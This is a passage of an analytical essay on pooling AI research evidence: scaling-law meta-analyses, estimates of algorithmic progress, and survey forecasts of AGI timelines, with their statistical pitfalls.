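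Part of that range comes from imperfect searches, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit. But a better search wouldn't remove the problem, because two curves within 1% of the best possible fit to a simulated dataset still differed 75-fold. In such curves, a change in one constant offsets a change in another, so averaging each constant separately across studies can produce a curve that fits none of the studies. It is safer to pool a quantity that every curve predicts, such as the loss at a given amount of compute within the range of the data.

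### Why scaling studies disagree

In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan concluded that training data should grow more slowly than model size. Chinchilla later found that both should grow at about the same rate. A meta-regression could never have explained this disagreement with only two studies. Later researchers instead reran the experiments, changing one thing at a time. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) recounts that Porian and colleagues reproduced both results by adjusting how the learning rate warmed up and decayed, which parameters counted towards model size, and other training settings.

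This is stronger evidence than any regression across studies because nothing else changed at the same time. It also shows which features a meta-regression would need, which many papers leave out. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling.

| What the paper provides | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| Training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the models were evaluated | 29 |
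| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or model checkpoints | 17 |

Most papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and some used only four. Only 13 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, so a pooled result would mostly describe small models.

The 17 papers with scores or checkpoints are the most useful, because an analyst can refit them all the same way. That removes differences in fitting method and gives every study a comparable standard error. But researchers who share data may also be more careful in other ways, so these papers may not represent the rest.

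### Many estimates from few sources

Pooling formulas assume that studies are independent, but the overlapping analyses of the 2024 speed-up are not. If six of them were equally precise and the errors of any two had a correlation of 0.8, together they would carry as much information as 1.2 independent analyses. A meta-analyst who treated all six as independent would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

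The largest meta-analysis of AI scaling, *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), has this problem. Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers for experiments that measured how robots' success rates changed with more data, larger models or more compute. They fitted a power law to each experiment and averaged the exponents, where a more negative exponent means faster improvement. The average was −0.28 for data and −0.25 for model size.

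For compute, the reported estimate is −0.141, with a 95% interval of −0.189 to −0.093. It is based on 24 fits, all from one paper that tried four training methods on each of six groups of tasks. If the six groups are the independent units, the interval becomes roughly −0.23 to −0.05, nearly twice as wide. Even the wider interval leaves out differences between papers, which nobody can estimate from one paper.

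Sartor and Thompson also conclude that pretraining gains more from compute than fine-tuning does. The four pretraining fits have the same average and interval as the four fits for kitchen tasks, so they appear to be the same four experiments. If so, the data can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the kitchen tasks.

The fits are fragile because the power law has three constants and the researchers accepted experiments with as few as three data points. A curve with three constants can usually pass through three points exactly, which leaves no residuals for estimating the error. The researchers also kept only the 87% of fits with exponents between −1 and 0. This excluded experiments in which performance got worse with scale, so the averages are probably too optimistic.

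Sartor and Thompson's count of emergent abilities is the closest thing to a pooled rate of emergence. They looked for cases where the smallest version had a 0% success rate and larger ones succeeded, and found them in 10 of 125 experiments on model size (8%) and 18 of 275 on data (7%). These rates are hard to interpret. Only 43 of the 125 model-size experiments had three or more data points, and two points can't distinguish a threshold from a steady rise. Sartor and Thompson also suspect that researchers leave out tasks on which their robots fail completely, the tasks where emergence could appear.

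Analysts have several ways to allow for dependence. Cluster-robust standard errors treat each paper or model family as one unit and estimate the uncertainty from differences between units. They become unreliable when there are few clusters. A multilevel model splits the real variation into parts:

$$y_{ij} = x_{ij}\beta + v_j + u_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $v_j$ is shared by all the estimates from paper $j$, and $u_{ij}$ is specific to one estimate. If the same models and benchmarks appear in many papers, the analyst can also add a term for each model and each benchmark. An analyst with access to the data can do better by resampling the models and rerunning every analysis on each resample, which directly measures how much the results vary together.

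*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) uses a multilevel meta-regression to study model size. The regression includes a term for each language model and each political issue, and it allows the effect of size to differ between issues. The average persuasive effect rose by 1.26 percentage points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the parameter count. The researchers also added squared and cubed terms to check for curvature, and varied their assumptions about models of unknown size. A meta-regression of thresholds could use the same design, replacing issues with benchmarks and including a hinge among the candidate curves.

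### When studies mislead about models

A pattern across studies may not hold for the models within them. Suppose three developers each find that a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points to a score. Their models average 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, and their average scores are 50, 45 and 40, because the developers of the smaller models used better data. A meta-regression on these averages would estimate that a tenfold increase in size lowers the score by 5 points. To avoid this, an analyst needs scores for individual models and must estimate the trend within each study separately from the differences between studies.

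*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives a real example of the risk. Across all its models, persuasion rose by 1.59 percentage points for every tenfold increase in scale, with an interval of 1.07 to 2.13. The researchers also gave one set of models the same final training to isolate the effect of scale, and concluded that differences in developers' own final training could easily outweigh it. In a comparison of finished models, an effect of training can therefore look like an effect of size, as on MMLU and GSM8K.

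### Pooling rates of algorithmic progress

Researchers have produced enough estimates of algorithmic progress to consider pooling them. Most are estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with intervals that together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

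Some of these intervals don't fit the standard model. One study's estimate is 3-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. On a log scale, the upper end is more than four times as far from the estimate as the lower end. The analyst could derive a standard error of 0.35 from the lower half or 1.56 from the upper half, and the smaller value would give the study about 19 times as much fixed-effect weight.

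Averaging the estimates would also hide why they differ. Ho and colleagues used one method on one dataset and got 4-fold or 5-fold a year when they took the effect of compute from Meta's first two LLaMA families, but 20-fold when they took it from LLaMA 3.1. Estimates depend on scale too. In the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM networks to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

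Pooling studies can't remove an error they all share. Epoch AI's article describes an objection from Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress. The statistical models assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have better or worse algorithms than the rest, the estimates are biased, and true growth could be as much as nine times slower than one estimate implies.

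Tadepalli (2026) nevertheless needed a single number for efficiency growth and combined four estimates to get it. The paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no extra computing power or researchers. One condition is that efficiency grows faster than research effort, whose growth Tadepalli puts at 0.86 a year on a log scale.

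| What the estimate measures | Log growth a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score, inferred from prices | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Compute to train a language model | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| The part of training gains that doesn't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Compute to train an image classifier | 0.92 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, just above 0.86, so the condition holds. Tadepalli chose the weights by judgement, giving half to the only estimate that measures the right quantity. Weighting by precision would not have worked, because the estimate of 0.09 came without an interval and Tadepalli borrowed one from another study. That is a sensible reason, but the conclusion depends on the weights. If they were equal, the average would be 0.79 and the condition would fail.

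The range around the average is also too narrow. Tadepalli averaged the uncertainties of the four sources without adding anything for the disagreement between them. The resulting 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02 doesn't include 0.09, one of the four estimates that were averaged. A random-effects model would have added a variance term, $\tau^2$, for that disagreement. But the four estimates are of four different quantities, so it is doubtful that they should be averaged.

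### What to record about a threshold claim

A meta-regression of threshold claims would most naturally pool the location of the threshold, but studies rarely observe it exactly. If a model family has versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters and only the larger one beats chance, the threshold lies between them. If neither does, it lies above 62 billion or doesn't exist. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can handle such ranges. Leaving out the families that never beat chance would make thresholds look lower than they are.

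For each claim, the analyst should record the features below.

| Feature | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Horizontal axis, and how the study counts parameters or compute | Different counts move the threshold |
| Scoring rule, chance score and number of questions | Each can create or hide a flat stretch |
| Number, range and spacing of model sizes | Wide gaps make smooth curves look sharp |
| Training runs per size | A single run may jump by luck |
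| Training data, final training and any practice on the task | Thresholds move with training |
| Prompt, tools and computing power for answering | Better conditions can reveal an ability earlier |
| Method for finding the threshold, and whether a smooth curve fits as well | Judgement by eye and formal tests aren't comparable |
| Number of tasks examined, including those without a threshold | Shows how heavily the study selected its results |
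| Standard error and how the study calculated it | Determines the weight |
| Names of all models and benchmarks | Reveals overlap between studies |

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies for every feature in a meta-regression. Using all ten features in the table would therefore require about a hundred independent studies, but far fewer language model families have published results at enough sizes. Researchers could realistically start with two or three features chosen in advance, such as the scoring rule and the spacing of model sizes, and publish the rest of the table for others to use.

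## Why AI forecasts are hard to pool

Two forecasts about AI can be decades apart because they concern different milestones, or because their organisers worded the question differently or asked different people. Each forecast seems to be a single year, which makes forecasts look easier to combine than threshold claims, so people average the years or search a series of them for a sudden shift in opinion. An average of the years can't show why the forecasts differ.

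### One milestone in two wordings

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016 with nearly the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One group estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The table shows when the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance, as given in the paper's 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues).

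| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Nobody knows why the task and occupation questions produced such different dates. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may lead people to give later dates. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people pictured physical work, or the year when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

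In 2023, 1,714 people answered the task question and 774 answered the occupation question. The average of the two dates is about 2068 if each respondent gets equal weight and about 2081 if each question does. Neither average is an answer to either question, and the first depends on how many people the organisers happened to assign to each wording.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The answer format also affects forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers. For the task wording, the median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance after 20 years. In the second group, the median probability was only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40.

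The organisers assigned the formats at random, so the format must have caused nearly all of this difference. After curve-fitting, the two halves' forecasts reached 50% probability in 17 and 34 years. Switching formats between surveys would have appeared to move the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

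The answers are also hard to average. Some people wrote "never", which the researchers entered as 100 million years. The mean time to an even chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. One "never" in every 128 answers is enough to produce that mean. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the probabilities at each year, which limits the influence of any one person. But Adamczewski found that the probabilities for automating every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0 and another near 1, so an average between the clusters is close to very few people's forecasts.

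Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year and combined the two wordings, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The same responses can therefore produce a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on decisions that most readers don't see.

### Two milestones called AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common milestone in forecasts, but forecasters define it in very different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters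 (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests).

In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg gave Patel a similar definition in 2023, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A typical person can't match a top professional in even one demanding occupation, let alone all of them, so minimal AGI could arrive long before the panel's milestone.

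The panel's dates are also conditional. The 2050 date applies only if the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. This date is approximate because multiplying the medians of two questions doesn't give the exact median of the product. The question was also about when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year it first exists.

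A forecaster could consistently give minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028 and the panel's AGI a 20% chance by 2039 if they expected a long wait between the two. But The Decoder reports that Legg expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, only three to six years after minimal AGI. Although the two published numbers are compatible, Legg and the median panellist probably disagree, largely about the wait between the two kinds of AGI, which neither number measures.

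One person's forecasts can look contradictory if they refer to different milestones. In ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg gives AGI an even chance by 2028 but calls its practical deployment "decades away", because costs must fall and robotics must mature. A collection of forecasts that labeled his entry only "AGI" could list either date.

### Conditional forecasts

Some surveys collect conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if something else happened first. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, given various hypothetical results. Such forecasts are useful for deciding in advance how to react to a test, but they don't belong in a pool with unconditional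 forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems have a 20% chance of passing some test, and gives a 50% chance of a large acceleration if they pass and 5% if they don't. The forecaster's overall probability of a large acceleration is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05$, or 14%. An analyst who enters 50% in the pool overstates that probability more than threefold.

### Who is asked and who answers

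Surveys of AI timelines go back at least to 1972, when Donald Michie polled attendees of a lecture series in London. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most respondents expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys since then and cites an estimate of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

The mix of forecasters can distort a collection of AI predictions in two ways. People who expect AI soon have more reason to make a public prediction, and some groups expect it sooner than others. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 collection of 95 dated predictions showed no clear difference between experts and non-experts. AI Impacts re-analysed the data with finer categories of expert and found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. To test whether publication favours early dates,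 it also compared volunteered predictions with survey answers. The volunteered ones were earlier, but by less than a decade at the median. Both comparisons need forecasts from the same period, because otherwise a change in opinion over time can look like a difference between groups.

Differences between the groups surveyed can also create a false trend. Zhang and colleagues observe that most dates forecast in surveys fell between 2035 and 2050, but since 2016 they have mostly fallen between 2040 and 2070. The groups surveyed changed at about the same time. A 2009 survey took place at an AGI conference. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, 72 of the 170 respondents came from an AGI conference and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out. The 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*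 (2017) went to everyone who had published at two general machine-learning conferences. A break test on this series could find a sharp turn towards later dates even if no researcher had changed their mind.

Forecasts still depend on how respondents are recruited. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters for a survey at the end of 2024, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. A year earlier, the AI Impacts respondents had put the same milestone at 2047.

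The known effects of non-response are small compared with that 17-year gap. Grace's *FAQ*, a 2025 page about the AI Impacts surveys, reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and that they expected the task milestone 11 years earlier than other respondents. Even if they made up 40% of everyone invited, correcting for their lower response rate would move the average by only about eight months. Still, 85% of those invited didn't respond, and the survey can't directly measure their opinions.

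### Survey dates and shared information

A few weeks can make a forecast obsolete. AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 during that time (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The best score on FrontierMath had been 2%, and o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The pooled median of 40% combines their forecasts with those of people who answered afterward, with very different information.

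Forecasters also read one another. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) treats other people's revisions as evidence for revising its author's forecast. A forecaster writing on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, then heard from several others that this seemed a bit high. Within a month, new results had made 10% feel right again. It is sensible to consider other informed people's views, but doing so makes pooled forecasts look more certain than they are.

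Suppose ten people make independent forecasts, each with a typical error of 10 years. Their average has a typical error of about 3.2 years. Now suppose each person moves their forecast halfway towards one famous outside forecast, which also has a typical error of 10 years. This halves the spread among the ten forecasts, so an analyst who assumes they are independent will calculate a typical error of about 1.6 years for the average. But the true typical error has risen to about 5.2 years, because all ten forecasts now share part of the famous forecast's error.

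Forecasts are also hard to pool when they rely on the same data. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding at a leading company. Anyone else who extrapolates those horizons will inherit the same measurement errors. The project has since changed its model, so even a revision by the same forecasters can reflect a new method as well as new evidence.

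### How accurate the forecasts have been

Most timeline forecasts can't be checked for years, but short-range ones can. The table gives AI Digest's results for 2025, from Epoch AI.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
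| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters came close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, although some had seen o3's score first. They overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified and clearly underestimated it on Cybench. Their largest error was underestimating revenue, even though they expected faster AI progress than nearly anyone else. This was partly because the starting figure was out of date, but tripling a more accurate figure of $6.4 billion in a year would still have given only $19.2 billion.

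Other groups have also been too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, cites the institute's 2025 finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU. In spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast the length of the longest task that AI would complete at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI had reached when the survey opened on 20 April. That implies a doubling about every 216 days, close to METR's long-run rate and less than half as fast as METR's estimate for the period since 2024. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

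These misses are not a good reason to move every long-range date forward, because the checks cover few questions and several depend on the same models. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Forecasters can also predict benchmark results well but misjudge how much benchmarks matter.

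### Testing for a break in opinion

To test whether opinion has shifted, researchers need to keep the question, the answer format and the method of pooling fixed. They also need to separate changes of opinion from changes in who took part. Suppose 50 academics expect a milestone in 2060 and 50 company researchers expect it in 2040, for an average of 2050. If the next survey has 20 academics and 80 company researchers, and neither group has changed its view, the average falls to 2044. Reweighting the groups to equal shares would restore 2050, but organisers can only reweight by characteristics they recorded.

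The 13-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys does well on these checks. The question and formats stayed the same. The 2023 round added four publication venues to the original two, but respondents from the original two had opinions very similar to the full sample's. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to compare the two years' answers from people given the fixed-probability format. The test trims extreme answers before comparing averages, so a few people who write "never" can't decide the result. The comparison gave p = 0.0001 for the task wording and p = 0.005 for the occupation wording.

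This is good evidence that opinion among researchers changed between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The cause is less certain, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters on AI safety all appeared in those months. The change was also uneven, since forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The three survey rounds, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, are too few to fit separate trends before and after 2022, so it is unclear whether opinion changed suddenly or gradually.

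Surveying the same people again avoids changes in the sample, but such panels are usually small. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The panel's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, while newly recruited researchers gave 2060, almost the same as the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the full 2016 data.

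The new sample's forecasts may look stable only because its milestone was easier. The new recruits considered machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the panel kept the 2016 definition, which covered every task. An easier milestone should be reached earlier, so the new definition could have hidden a shift toward later dates. The panel's forecast did move 14 years later, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

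Zhang and colleagues used a randomisation test to assess the change between samples. The test shuffles the labels "2016" and "2019" among the forecasts many times, recalculates the gap between the two pooled curves each time, and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. If the same people answer both surveys, the test should instead randomly swap each person's two answers, so that stable differences between people don't add noise.

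The Forecasting Research Institute compared two ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, given nine months apart by a larger panel of 264 experts and superforecasters. On the rating scale, 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by as much. If those shares refer to the 264, about 40 people moved up and 29 moved down, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The averages use everyone's answers, so they can detect a smaller shift, but opinion clearly didn't move sharply in one direction.

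Public statements by well-known individuals form a kind of panel. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 had cut this to two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The middle of his range moved about four calendar years earlier. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares his January forecast of five to ten years with his May forecast of "2030 plus or minus a year". In January, Hassabis had defined AGI to include the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, as well as physical skill. Unless he used the same definition each time, it is hard to tell how much of the change is in the forecast rather than the definition. Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments take AI seriously.

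Legg's forecasts have a smaller version of this problem. In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with 50% "by 2028", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg's 65% forecast in November was for "before 2028". If "by 2028" included 2028 itself, Legg's confidence rose by more than 15 points, because the later forecast allowed one year less.

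Among a wider set of forecasters, *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* found that all but one of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Comparing forecasters with their own earlier dates keeps changes in who is forecasting from affecting the result, but people who publish a revision are more likely to have changed their minds than people who stay silent. An organiser should ask everyone again on a fixed date, including those whose forecasts haven't changed.

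### When to pool

There is a reasonable case for pooling. The average of many noisy guesses can be more accurate than most of them, because forecasters who answer the same question at the same time make different mistakes that partly cancel. Having a single pooled forecast also makes selective quotation harder. Adamczewski found that people report AI Impacts' task dates far more often than its occupation dates, which are decades later.

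None of this helps when the forecasts are about different events. The random-effects formula could be applied to dates for minimal AGI, the panel's AGI and full automation, but its $\tau^2$ would mostly measure differences between definitions. Weighting by precision would make the pooled forecast worse. The interval around AI Impacts' forecast narrowed in 2023 because the sample was larger, not because researchers agreed more. It shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion, which could still be wrong.

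Forecasts are therefore best pooled only when they concern the same milestone and come from the same survey round, with results for each group and question wording shown beside the total. The spread of answers deserves as much prominence as the central estimate. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. An analyst who still needs one number across groups has to weight them by judgement, because the few accuracy checks so far give little reason to trust forecasters who predict early dates more than those who predict late ones.
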